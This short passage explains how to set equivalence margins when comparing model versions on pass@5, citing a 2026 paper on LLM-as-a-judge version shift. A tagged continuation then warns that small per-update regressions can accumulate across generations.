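Developers have to choose the margin before they see the data, because any model passes if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from its own results, so it uses them only to state which effects the data rule out. When a margin is too wide to defend as negligible, the paper calls the result inconclusive. By the same reasoning, the developer could report that B's pass@5 is probably no more than 5.7 points higher than A's, but not that B has passed.

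The paper also warns that its limits don't rule out small effects building up over repeated generations. A developer who allows each update to be 2 points worse than the last could lose 10 points over five updates, even though every update passed its test. Comparing each new model with the same early model, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would reveal the decline.
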